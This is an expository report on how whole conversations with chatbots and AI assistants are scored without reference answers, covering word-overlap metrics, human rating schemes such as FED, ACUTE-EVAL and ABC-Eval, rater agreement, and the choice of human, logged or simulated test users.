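# Scoring whole conversations: how dialogue systems are evaluated without reference answers

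## What does it mean to score a whole conversation without a model answer?

A dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, in writing or in speech. Examples include chatbots that talk about anything, telephone services that book tables, and assistants built on large language models (programs that learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of it). The first well-known dialogue system, ELIZA, dates from the 1960s and matched the user's words against scripted patterns. In ELIZA's time, according to *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers relied on satisfaction surveys and informal versions of the Turing test. Human ratings remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for scores that a program can compute.

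In this report, a reply is one message written by the dialogue system. An exchange is one user message and the reply to it. Many authors call this a turn, though some use that word for a single message. A reference is a model answer, usually written by a person, that an evaluator compares with a reply. A score is reference-free if a program or a person can produce it from the conversation alone.

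### A conversation that fails although its replies pass

In an invented chat, a woman writes that she is cooking for four on Saturday, that one guest has a nut allergy, and that she needs a main course. The chatbot suggests a mushroom risotto, which takes about forty minutes. She asks for a starter, and it suggests tomato soup. She asks for a dessert, and it suggests an almond cake, which keeps well overnight. She asks what else she could serve, and it again suggests a mushroom risotto, which takes about forty minutes. Finally she asks how much rice to buy, and it asks how many people are coming.

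Each of the five replies is fluent, polite and a sensible response to the message just before it, but the conversation as a whole is a dangerous failure.

A reply-level score rates one reply given its context, the earlier messages in the conversation. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2023), in *Towards Multilingual Automatic Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, write it as a function f(c, r) that takes the context c and the reply r and returns a number s. The score can depend heavily on how much context is included. Suppose a rater scores the dinner chat from 1 to 5 and reads only the user's latest message before each reply. All five replies earn a 5. With the full history, the same rater might give 5, 5, 1, 2 and 2, because the almond cake ignores the allergy, the second risotto repeats the first, and the woman has already said that there will be four people.

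The simplest way to score the conversation from these reply-level scores is to average them, which gives 3. A chat of five dull but harmless replies, each scored 3, gets the same average. Averaging treats the almond cake as one weak reply among five, though it is the only reply that matters for the allergic guest. A conversation-level score is a single score for all the messages together, and a rater who gives one can give a low score because of the cake alone.

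Some current evaluations score both single turns and whole conversations. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), a program checks after every exchange which of the user's aims the car's assistant has met. When the conversation ends, an evaluator scores the full dialogue on each quality dimension, and the overall success score combines those scores with the final state of the aims. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) applies its conversation-level criteria once, to the finished transcript, and they cover consistency across messages, the meaning that has built up, and whether the speakers reached their goal. Scores for six-turn conversations were about 16 points higher than scores for isolated translations for Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-Flash, and 4.5 points lower for NLLB. In a follow-up pilot, the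 researchers traced most of this gap to the way they had generated the checklists for the conversations, so a difference between the two levels does not necessarily reflect a difference in the systems.

Two 2026 papers give better evidence that the levels differ. *TurnWise* (2026) holds general ability constant by comparing a model's answers inside longer conversations with the same model's answers to equivalent single prompts, and concludes that skill in conversation is a separate dimension. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) replays the user's last message with and without the messages before it. Dropping the earlier messages produced a materially different answer in a weighted 44.7% of cases, as judged by a language model. An evaluator who tests last messages in isolation is therefore often testing answers that no user would have received.

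A conversation-level score can still miss what matters. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) proposes a reference-free score for conversations in which the user is looking for information. The score adds up the new and relevant information in each reply and discounts repetition. The second risotto would get almost no credit. The almond cake would get full credit because it is new and relevant to a question about dessert. He and colleagues say explicitly that their score does not cover safety or factual correctness.

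### Why model answers fail

The obvious alternative is to write a reference answer and measure how close the chatbot's reply comes to it. Researchers in machine translation had done this for years with BLEU, which scores shared wording. BLEU calculates the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for replies that are too short. Because the mean is geometric, one share of zero makes the whole score zero.

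Suppose the reference answer to a question about dessert is "Bake a lemon cake, which keeps well overnight", and the chatbot writes "Bake an almond cake, which keeps well overnight". Six of the eight words match, as do four of the seven word pairs, three of the six three-word sequences and two of the five four-word sequences. The score is the fourth root of 0.75 × 0.57 × 0.5 × 0.4, about 0.54, which is high for conversation. If the reference answer to a question about a starter is a green salad, a suggestion of tomato soup scores 0, even though it is a good answer.

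Many different replies can suit one message, so a good reply may look nothing like the reference. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), one friend proposes a film. The reference reply declines and asks for something more active. The system's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing, and BLEU gives it 0. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) shows that a bad reply can also score high. In its example, the reference speaker says yes, they love going to Disney World every year. A reply that changes only "Yes" to "No" scores 89 out of 100, while a natural paraphrase scores 3.

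Examples prove little about a metric's general behaviour, so researchers ask people to rate a set of replies, then score the same set with the metric and check how well the two rankings agree. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which runs from -1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). If there are no ties, the formula is 1 - 6 × Σd² / (n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For example, suppose people rank five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Ignoring signs, the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The correlation is 1 - 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. This is a high correlation, but a random ordering of five items would do at least as well one time in fifteen. Many studies also report the Pearson correlation, which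 uses the scores themselves and measures how nearly they fall on a straight line.

Rater agreement is how closely different people's ratings of the same conversation match. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When agreement is low, there is no settled human judgement to compare a metric against.

Liu and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings in 2016, when many researchers were reporting BLEU for chatbots without having checked it this way. They asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, and dropped two whose ratings agreed too little with the rest. The volunteers rated five replies to each of 20 contexts from Twitter, and as many from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. BLEU's four-word version had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with the ratings on Twitter and 0.12 on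 Ubuntu, the latter indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random halves, the halves correlated at about 0.95, so the volunteers agreed with each other far more than BLEU agreed with them. Part of the reason was that only four replies had a four-word score above a billionth, and the remaining scores mostly reflected a tiny constant that programmers add to avoid zeros.

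Adding more reference answers helps, but not enough. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) give the example of an emergency call in which someone reports a break-in. The reference reply is a question about when it happened, but asking whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house would be just as good. They paid people to write four more references for each context in a test set and scored each reply against the closest of the five. BLEU's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.22. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, concluded that nobody could collect enough references to cover the possible replies.

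Word-overlap metrics also agreed poorly with human ratings in later tests. In *DRE* (2025), BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all had correlations below 0.4 on three sets of dialogues. Zhang and Traum found that BLEU's average correlations with their two human raters were 0.15 and 0.02, while the raters correlated with each other at 0.44. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 dialogues.

References work better when the question leaves little room for different answers. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, contrast asking what kinds of salad someone likes with asking how to make a Caesar salad. They had GPT-4o answer 100 open-ended questions and continue 100 of their own task-centred dialogues, twice each. The two responses agreed in content 74% of the time for the questions and 93% for the dialogues. Two answers from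 one model probably differ less than answers from two people, so the true figures may be lower. On their data, a measure of how close a reply's meaning was to the reference correlated with human content ratings at 0.58, higher than any language-model judge they tried. But they had asked people to rate how closely each reply matched the reference in content, which favours a measure of closeness to the reference.

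Whether a reply is consistent with facts the user stated earlier can also be checked against a right answer. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests whether models keep to such constraints over conversations of 12 to 76 turns, using answers its designers fixed in advance. This kind of test would catch the error in the almond cake example.

### Scripts and live conversations

All the comparisons with BLEU above use static evaluation, in which the evaluator gives the system a fixed, pre-written context and judges its reply. In interactive evaluation, the system holds a live conversation, so its earlier mistakes affect what follows. The person chatting may also do the rating, or a program called a simulated user may take that person's place.

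Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chat and found that 16 used static human evaluation and two used interactive evaluation. They object that a single reply to a fixed context cannot show whether a system is repetitive, inconsistent or forgetful, or whether it recovers from a misunderstanding. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* that if the evaluator restores the correct history before every reply, an error in one exchange never affects the next. In a static test of the dinner chat, the scriptwriter would have supplied the first main course, and the chatbot might never have had the chance to repeat itself.

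Static tests are still used because they are easy to run and put every system in the same position. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, also uses them to avoid what it calls conversation drift. If we played the woman's recorded messages to a different chatbot and it proposed a lamb stew, her later question about how much rice to buy would no longer make sense, and neither would any reference written for it. Writing references for every path a conversation might take is possible only if there are few paths. In a live conversation, an evaluator has to score what was actually said.

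*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) notes that most reference-free methods still score single replies given a fixed conversation history, rather than whole conversations.

### Chat and tasks

What counts as a good conversation also depends on its purpose. When the user has a task, such as booking a train, evaluators can check whether the system completed it and how efficiently. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) names task success and efficiency as the two main aspects, and efficiency largely means length. Open-ended chat has no task to complete, and length can mean something different there. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) points out that a short conversation is better for a customer with a simple question, while a long one with a social chatbot may be a sign that the user is enjoying it. The criteria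 for the two kinds of conversation overlap in practice. Guan and colleagues observe that an assistant can answer every question correctly and still fail overall because its replies are confusing or inconsistent. This is one reason researchers ask people to rate qualities such as coherence (how well the messages follow from one another and form one understandable conversation) as well as success.

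### Four families of method

Reference-free methods for scoring a conversation fall into four families. Some measure features of the text, such as new information, which He and colleagues measure. Others predict the user's reaction, for example by computing the probability a language model assigns to the user's next message being a complaint. Trained metrics are models that learn from many examples to tell good conversations from bad ones. LLM judges are large language models prompted either to rate one conversation on a scale (pointwise judging) or to choose the better of two (pairwise judging).

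## What do people judge when they rate a whole conversation?

Researchers check methods from all four families against human ratings, so it matters what people respond to when they rate a conversation and how consistent their ratings are. The FED dataset is a good place to start because the same people rated both single replies and whole conversations.

### Better replies, worse conversations

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, built the FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog) dataset from 124 written conversations that Google researchers had released. They also gave the name FED to an automatic metric. In 40 of the conversations, a person chatted with Meena, then Google's chatbot. In 44, the partner was Mitsuku, which had won the 2018 Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on the Turing test. In the other 40, two people talked, with one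 standing in for the system. Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each conversation without knowing which system had taken part.

Each worker first saw three replies, one after another, and judged whether each was interesting, engaging, specific, relevant, correct (free of misunderstanding), semantically appropriate, understandable and fluent. Then the worker read the whole conversation and judged the system on ten qualities:

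- coherence, including whether the conversation flows well
- error recovery
- consistency of the information it gives
- diversity of its replies
- topic depth
- likeability
- understanding of the user
- flexibility towards the user and their interests
- informativeness
- inquisitiveness

Most questions offered "no", "somewhat" and "yes", scored as 1, 2 and 3. The questions about whether a reply was understandable and whether a conversation was consistent offered only "no" and "yes", scored as 0 and 1. Workers also gave each reply and each conversation an overall rating from 1 to 5.

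| Average rating | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, overall (1–5) | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole conversation, overall (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Coherence (1–3) | 2.20 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Diversity (1–3) | 2.23 | 2.46 | 2.88 |
| Topic depth (1–3) | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.78 |

Meena scored higher than people on all eight qualities rated for single replies, but lower on all ten rated for whole conversations. Mitsuku's replies were rated about as good as people's, yet its conversations scored a point and a half lower. In whole conversations, Meena came close to people on coherence but fell well short on topic depth and diversity, which are hard to judge from one reply. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a weaker reply can sometimes lead to a better conversation.

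A harsh group of raters cannot explain the reversal, because the same workers gave both sets of ratings. Chance could explain it, but probably doesn't. If ratings of individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.8, then with 120 replies on each side the standard error of the difference is between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on how alike the replies within one conversation are. The observed difference is 0.34. The choice of replies is a bigger worry. Workers saw only three per conversation, and the paper describes these as "hand-selected" in one place and "randomly sampled" in another. Someone who picks replies by hand may choose too few or too many of the "yeah, same here" messages that fill human chat, and either would shift the average rating for human replies. The safer conclusion is that ratings of a few replies can rank systems differently from ratings of whole conversations, but the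 size of the effect is uncertain.

Mehri and Eskenazi report high rater agreement, measured as the Spearman correlation between one worker's rating and the average of the others. It was 0.56 for consistency and between 0.77 and 0.84 for the other nine conversation qualities and the overall rating. Before calculating this, they removed outliers by dropping whichever of the five ratings was furthest from the average if its distance was more than half the standard deviation. The furthest rating always meets that condition unless all five are equal. If four workers give a 4 and one gives a 5, the average is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the 5 is dropped. Because they removed a rating every time workers disagreed, the true agreement must be lower.

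The paper attributes raters' low agreement on consistency to the missing "somewhat" option. Another likely cause is that raters judged almost every conversation with Meena or a person to be consistent (0.95 and 0.98 out of 1), which left few differences for them to agree on.

To find out which qualities matter most, Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the ten qualities. They converted the regression weights to percentages with a softmax, which turns each weight w into e^w divided by the sum of all such terms. Likeability came first with 12.0%, followed by understanding and coherence with about 11% each, while informativeness and consistency came last with about 8%. Ten equally important qualities would get 10% each, and even a quality with no influence would get a positive share, so the ranking is weak evidence. Raters also tend to give related qualities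 similar scores, which makes the separate weights unstable.

Another problem, which Mehri and colleagues note, is that the field has no standard list of qualities or definitions, so different teams call the same quality "fluency", "readability" or "grammaticality". FED's question about coherence also covers flow, so a rater who thinks that a conversation makes sense but drags has to give one answer for both.

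### A score or a choice

FED used Likert rating scales, which depend on each rater's own standard. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) argue in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* that choosing the better of two conversations is easier, because the rater does not have to keep that standard consistent across conversations.

Li, Weston and Roller (2019) had already turned this idea into a procedure, *ACUTE-EVAL*. A rater sees two complete conversations side by side, with the two chatbots' messages in colour and the human messages in grey, and answers one question about the chatbots. The first pair tests the rater by showing a conversation between two people beside one with a weak chatbot. The researchers exclude anyone who prefers the chatbot.

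They also tested 13 wordings. When they asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", 87.5% of raters gave the same answer. When they asked which speaker was more boring, only 69.6% did. Wording probably matters, but each figure comes from about 20 answers on one hand-picked pair of conversations, so the gap between these two questions is only three or four people.

On chats about Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-EVAL found significant differences in engagingness for eight pairs of speakers, and scales found them for six. On another task, speakers play a character and get to know each other. Of the nine pairs with scale results on that task, scales found significant differences for five and ACUTE-EVAL for three. ACUTE-EVAL found differences for all nine only when raters read self-chats, in which a chatbot plays both sides. Self-chats take less human effort, but one model produced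 nonsense when it talked to itself and came last, although it had ranked in the middle when it talked to people.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, later got the opposite result, with scales separating their four chatbots more often than choices did for most qualities. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, give a reason such studies disagree. They compared Facebook's BlenderBot with three altered versions of it: one that could write shorter replies, one much smaller model, and one without the final training on conversations. They expected the full version to win each time and asked how clearly each method would show it. The table gives the share of comparisons the full version won when people were asked which chatbot they preferred.

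| The other version | Choosing between replies during a live chat | Choosing between whole conversations | Rating whole conversations on a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could write shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Was much smaller | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| Had no conversation training | 93% | 70% | 71% |

No method won everywhere. The first method may have done so well against the untrained version because people in the middle of a chat notice at once when a reply makes no sense. Some of its 93% win rate comes from the way of counting, however. The full version won 82% of the individual choices, but 93% of the conversations when the researchers counted which version won the most choices in each. A high win rate also doesn't prove that a method is good. Differences in length are obvious when two conversations appear side by side, and raters who chose the longer replies often mentioned information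 and detail, but that doesn't show that the longer replies made the conversation better.

Smith and colleagues also found that, in chats of only six replies, ratings of later replies predicted the final rating of the conversation better than ratings of earlier ones. A person's score for a whole conversation is therefore probably not an average of their opinions during it. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) reports similar evidence from a pilot in which four people talked to a robot. They rated their enjoyment at 3.92 on average during the conversation and 4.50 afterwards.

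Scales were less stable than choices. Smith and colleagues noticed that scale scores shifted with the day they were collected, so they had to test all four chatbots at the same time. But choices took more work, about six hours per pair of chatbots for each question, while scales took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered three questions at once. Comparing every pair of ten chatbots on a single question would take about 270 hours, against 44 hours with scales.

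*FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reduces this work by letting a person talk to several chatbots at once. After each message, the person picks the best of the anonymous replies, and that reply goes into a history that all the chatbots share. For five English-language chatbots, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with ratings from a separate group of people. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two anonymous systems and vote for one, reached 0.55 with the same number of rated replies. Five systems are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Because the history is shared, no chatbot continues a conversation made up only of its own replies, so a tendency to repeat or contradict itself may never show.

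### Making scales repeatable

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) tried to make rating scales more reliable in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They asked workers to hold six conversations each, mostly on topics of their own choice, and to rate each one right after it ended. The workers moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was consistent or that it kept repeating itself. The researchers then subtracted each worker's own average from every score and divided by that worker's standard deviation. An 80 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, and so does a 60 from someone who averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20.

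One of the six chatbots was a decoy that answered with random, scrambled sentences. Ji and colleagues excluded every worker who did not score the decoy significantly lower than the other chatbots. This removed 31% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second, so studies without such a check may include many unreliable ratings.

The two runs used the same ten chatbots, and the chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969. The correlation is this high partly because the chatbots ranged from good to very poor, and rankings of very unequal systems are easy to repeat. The two runs agreed 82% of the time on which chatbot in a pair was significantly better. How "robotic" a chatbot seemed was the least repeatable quality, with a correlation of 0.65.

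A run cost no more than 250 dollars, mainly because the pay was low. Workers received 99 cents for six conversations of nearly seven minutes each, or about 1.50 dollars an hour. At the 20 dollars an hour that Finch and colleagues paid their raters, the 1,525 conversations of the first run would have cost about 3,400 dollars.

### Marking what goes wrong

Finch and colleagues suspected that raters disagree because words like "quality" and "engaging" are vague. In their alternative, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), raters answer yes-or-no questions about every reply. The 16 labels include whether the chatbot contradicts itself, contradicts or misremembers something the user said, repeats itself, ignores the user, gets a fact wrong, violates common sense or shows empathy. A conversation's score on each label is the share of replies with that label.

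In the dinner chat from the previous section, a rater would mark both the almond cake and the question about how many people are coming as contradicting what the user had said, and the second risotto as repetition. The conversation would score 40% for contradicting the user and 20% for repetition. These scores are much more informative than an average of 3, but a suggestion that could cause an allergic reaction counts the same as a question the user had already answered.

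To compare methods, Finch and colleagues had 46 students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots, about 30 messages each. Paid annotators then rated every conversation in four ways: with the behaviour labels, with scales for each reply, with scales for the whole conversation, and by choosing between two conversations. A second annotator rated 100 of the conversations, and agreement was higher for most of the behaviour labels than for the other methods. The labels also better predicted how the students had rated the quality of their chats. Errors of common sense, poor empathy, irrelevance and inconsistency mattered most, and factual knowledge mattered little. In contrast, consistency ranked last in FED's regression, possibly because FED uses a single yes-or-no verdict on a whole conversation, while ABC-Eval counts contradictions reply by reply.

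The four chatbots form six pairs. Labels for factual errors distinguished the chatbots in all six pairs, and labels for self-contradiction did so in five. Ratings of overall quality distinguished them in four pairs when the researchers averaged ratings of individual replies, but in only one when annotators rated the whole conversation, and in only one when they chose between conversations. Averaged reply scores were thus more sensitive than conversation-level scores in this experiment, but they took longer to collect. Annotators took a median of 19.9 minutes per conversation to rate every reply on scales and 15.2 to apply the final set of behaviour labels, compared with 2.8 to rate the whole conversation on scales and 4.4 to choose between conversations. Finch and colleagues still recommend rating whole conversations on scales to measure overall quality, and using the labels to find out what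 is wrong.

Two things weaken the case for ABC-Eval. The researchers chose the final labels by how well they performed on the same 400 conversations. They also selected the chatbots in October 2021, when common-sense errors appeared in 15 to 20% of replies. If a current system makes such errors far less often, many of its conversations will contain none for the labels to record.

### The person in the chat and the person reading it

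The raters in FED, ACUTE-EVAL and ABC-Eval judged conversations they had not taken part in, while Ji and colleagues asked workers to rate their own chats. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) used the same 400 conversations to test whether it matters who rates them. It compared ratings from the students who had taken part in the chats, other students, paid annotators and three chatbot developers. Agreement between groups rarely exceeded 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like Cohen's kappa but suits numerical scales and any number of raters.

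When rating overall quality on a scale, the paid annotators had an alpha of 0.23 with the students who had chatted and 0.29 with one another. Much of the apparent disagreement between participants and observers is therefore the ordinary disagreement between any two people. When results were averaged over many conversations, the groups compared the chatbots similarly using scales but differed more when making choices. The developers saw larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did, but there were only three developers. On consistency and informativeness, the two groups of outside readers were closest to each other, which suggests that not having taken part in the conversation helps with more factual questions.

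In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) compared participants' and outside readers' ratings of chatbots meant to show empathy. Participants acted out an emotional situation, talked to a chatbot and rated it. New workers then read and rated the same conversations. Their ratings correlated with the participants' at only 0.32. Participants had rated the chatbots differently in happy and sad situations, but the readers' ratings did not show this difference. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outside readers are a poor substitute for participants.

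But the readers also barely agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.11 for the overall rating. If we treat that as the reliability of one reader, the average of three readers has a reliability of about 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) = 0.27, and its correlation with anything else could not be much above √0.27 = 0.52. The correlation of 0.32 therefore reflects careless or inconsistent reading as well as a different point of view. GPT-4, given detailed instructions, reached 0.58 on the same conversations, so the text contained clues to the participants' opinions that these readers missed.

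Some of the disagreement between users and observers is real. *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024) describes people who talked to a robot and then rated how much they had enjoyed it. One participant used the robot mainly for requests, many of which failed, and gave low scores. Observers rated the conversation higher because the participant had laughed off the failures and carried on. Another participant discussed a controversial topic, kept glancing at the experimenter, perhaps to avoid being judged, and gave high scores. Observers cannot see private frustration, and participants may be polite. Neither rating is simply correct, so a metric that agrees with observers may still be a bad guide to what users felt.

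### Rating both speakers

FED and ACUTE-EVAL ask people to judge the system and disregard its partner. In *Interaction Matters*, Gao, Roever and Lau (2024) instead evaluate how both speakers interact. They used 120 half-hour conversations between Chinese speakers of English as a second language, with no chatbot involved. Raters scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on topic management, tone, opening and closing. For topic management, 1 means the speakers drop the topic, 3 means they continue with the same content, and 5 means they take it somewhere new. Tone runs from very formal to very informal. For the opening, 1 means the speakers start the discussion without a greeting, and for the closing, 5 means they sum up and end smoothly.

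The raters also marked 17 small features in the text, including backchannels (signals such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening), sentences that one speaker begins and the other finishes, and reference words such as "she". Gao and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the four labels from these features. The models did better than BERT, a language model that worked from the text, and reference words were among the most useful features. The raters had first practised on six conversations and discussed their mistakes. Their average alpha for the four labels was 0.65, far higher than for the chatbot ratings by untrained readers.

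Because they had so few conversations, the researchers cut them into 625 pieces of at most 12 turns and gave each piece the labels of the whole conversation. New raters scored 60 of the pieces, and their scores correlated at 0.72 with the inherited ones. Inheriting labels is reasonable for tone but makes less sense for openings and closings, since a piece from the middle of a conversation has neither.

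The labels would need changes before anyone used them to evaluate chatbots. A top score for informality suits a chat between students but not a bank's assistant. A user who answers every question with one word would also lower the topic management score, however good the chatbot's replies were.

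## Who should the system talk to when it is being tested?

A conversation's score depends partly on the user, because the user also shapes the conversation. If the woman in the dinner chat had mentioned the nut allergy in every message, the chatbot would probably never have suggested an almond cake.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured this effect with τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent (a system that can act as well as talk) to change an order or return a purchase. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent gave the right information and left the shop's database in the right state. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The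 difference is about three times its standard error, though it comes from only three runs per customer.

Evaluators can choose among recruited people, logs of real use, the system itself, other systems, and a language model that plays the user.

### Recruited people

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper on Google's Meena, workers chatted with a chatbot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 messages. They knew from the start that it was a program. They marked each reply as sensible or not and specific or not, and the researchers collected 100 conversations per model.

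Longer conversations cost more. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid workers $20 an hour to use nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. The conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average and cost $5.33 each for tutoring and $6.50 for documents.

Testing a system with recruited people typically distorts the conversations because those people don't need anything from it. Dou and colleagues found that random problems led to shallow, generic chats, so they let workers choose a problem or topic that interested them. They also asked workers who were writing documents to answer at least six questions about their plans before the chat began.

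The results also depend on which people test the system. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of workers who took the same maths problem to the same assistant, and in 12 pairs only one worker reached the right answer. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced the simulated customers with people, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after they accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent's score would therefore have been noticeably different if most of the testers had come from one group.

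### Logs of real use

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes don't have to pretend, and public recordings of their conversations are free, but sorting them takes work. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of chats between people and chatbots. They removed conversations that were short or not in English, grouped the rest by topic, and searched the groups by hand for conversations with at least four turns on a single task.

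This filter also removes anyone who got a useless answer and left after one message. Logs rarely show what the user thought, and replaying them to a different chatbot leads to conversation drift, as it would with the dinner chat. They also age quickly. Nearly half of the 1,821 WildChat conversations that Huang (2026) analysed in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* date from 2023.

### The system talking to itself

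Self-play, which produced the self-chats in ACUTE-EVAL, needs only computing time and at most an opening line from the developer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored chats of this kind automatically in 2019.

In self-play, a chatbot talks to a copy of itself, so one that tends to repeat itself gets a partner that does the same. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, point to the "bliss spirals" that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which two copies of Claude drifted into mystical talk within tens of turns. A human user would probably have changed the subject. Self-play can reveal such a tendency but is a poor guide to how often users would encounter it.

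### Systems talking to each other

In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had different chatbots talk to each other and asked people only to read the conversations. Each pair of chatbots held 45 conversations. The researchers made three versions of each one, cut off after two, three and five exchanges, or after one, two and three in a collection of shorter conversations. They mixed in conversations between people and asked readers to label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. Two people read each version, and no one read more than one version of the same conversation.

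A chatbot wins a reading if its label is more human than its opponent's, with "unsure" ranking between "human" and "bot". Its win rate against an opponent is its share of their combined wins, so ties don't count. In conversations where the speakers play characters, BlenderBot had a win rate of 0.56 against its closest rival and 0.95 against a chatbot the researchers had deliberately undertrained.

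The cuts show how long a chatbot can pass as human. If someone who reads three exchanges labels it a bot, it was recognizable within those three, and if the label is "human" or "unsure", it lasted at least three. Deriu and colleagues combined these partial observations with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. The resulting ranking matched the ranking by win rate, except for two chatbots that neither method could reliably separate. Chatbots that gave sensible replies generally lasted longer, but whether replies were specific mostly made no difference.

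Deriu and colleagues estimated that comparing five chatbots would take 160 minutes if people read conversations and 20,000 minutes if people chatted with the bots. The saving appears much smaller when calculated from their own figures. A hundred four-minute chats with each of five chatbots take 2,000 minutes. Their reading method needed about 40 conversations per pair of chatbots for a stable ranking, and each conversation got six readings of about 24 seconds, which makes 960 minutes for the ten pairs. With ten chatbots there are 45 pairs, so reading would take about 4,320 minutes, slightly longer than the 4,000 minutes of chatting.

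Spot the Bot's ranking also differed from one based on chats with people. In the ConvAI2 chatbot contest, Hugging Face's entry was among the top systems and the chatbot KVMemNN was only the baseline, but KVMemNN ranked higher in Spot the Bot. Passing as human is also a questionable aim for an assistant, since one that honestly says it is a program would lose.

Sato, Kishinami and colleagues (2022), in *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, objected to having the competitors talk to each other, an arrangement they call all-play-all. A team cannot include a rival's unreleased system, and it can influence the result by choosing which systems take part. Their alternative has five steps:

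1. Choose the systems to evaluate. The experiment had 11.
2. Choose a fixed set of public chatbots as partners, which every research team can use. The experiment had 24, with different designs and training data.
3. Have each system hold 600 conversations with each partner. Two opening messages come from a collection of human conversations, and the two chatbots then write five messages each.
4. Score each of the system's replies with the FED metric, which uses a language model to estimate how likely certain user reactions are.
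5. Average the scores within each conversation, then across conversations, and rank the systems.

To check the ranking, people held 50 conversations with each of the 11 systems, and five workers rated each conversation. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each automatic ranking and the human one.

| Partner | Specific replies | Sensible replies | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
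| The other systems under test | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Fixed partners (bipartite play) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The advantage over self-play is small. Moving one system four places in an otherwise perfect ranking of 11 lowers the correlation by 0.09, which is more than any of these differences. The correlations themselves are probably too high, because the researchers chose the version of FED by checking it against ratings of the same human conversations.

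The case for fixed partners therefore rests on fairness, which Sato and colleagues tested directly. They put one system at a disadvantage by entering it in an all-play-all contest with two similar systems and one rival. Similar chatbots tend to repeat each other, which lowers their FED scores. Of the 13 comparisons the rival had lost under fair conditions, it won four in this contest.

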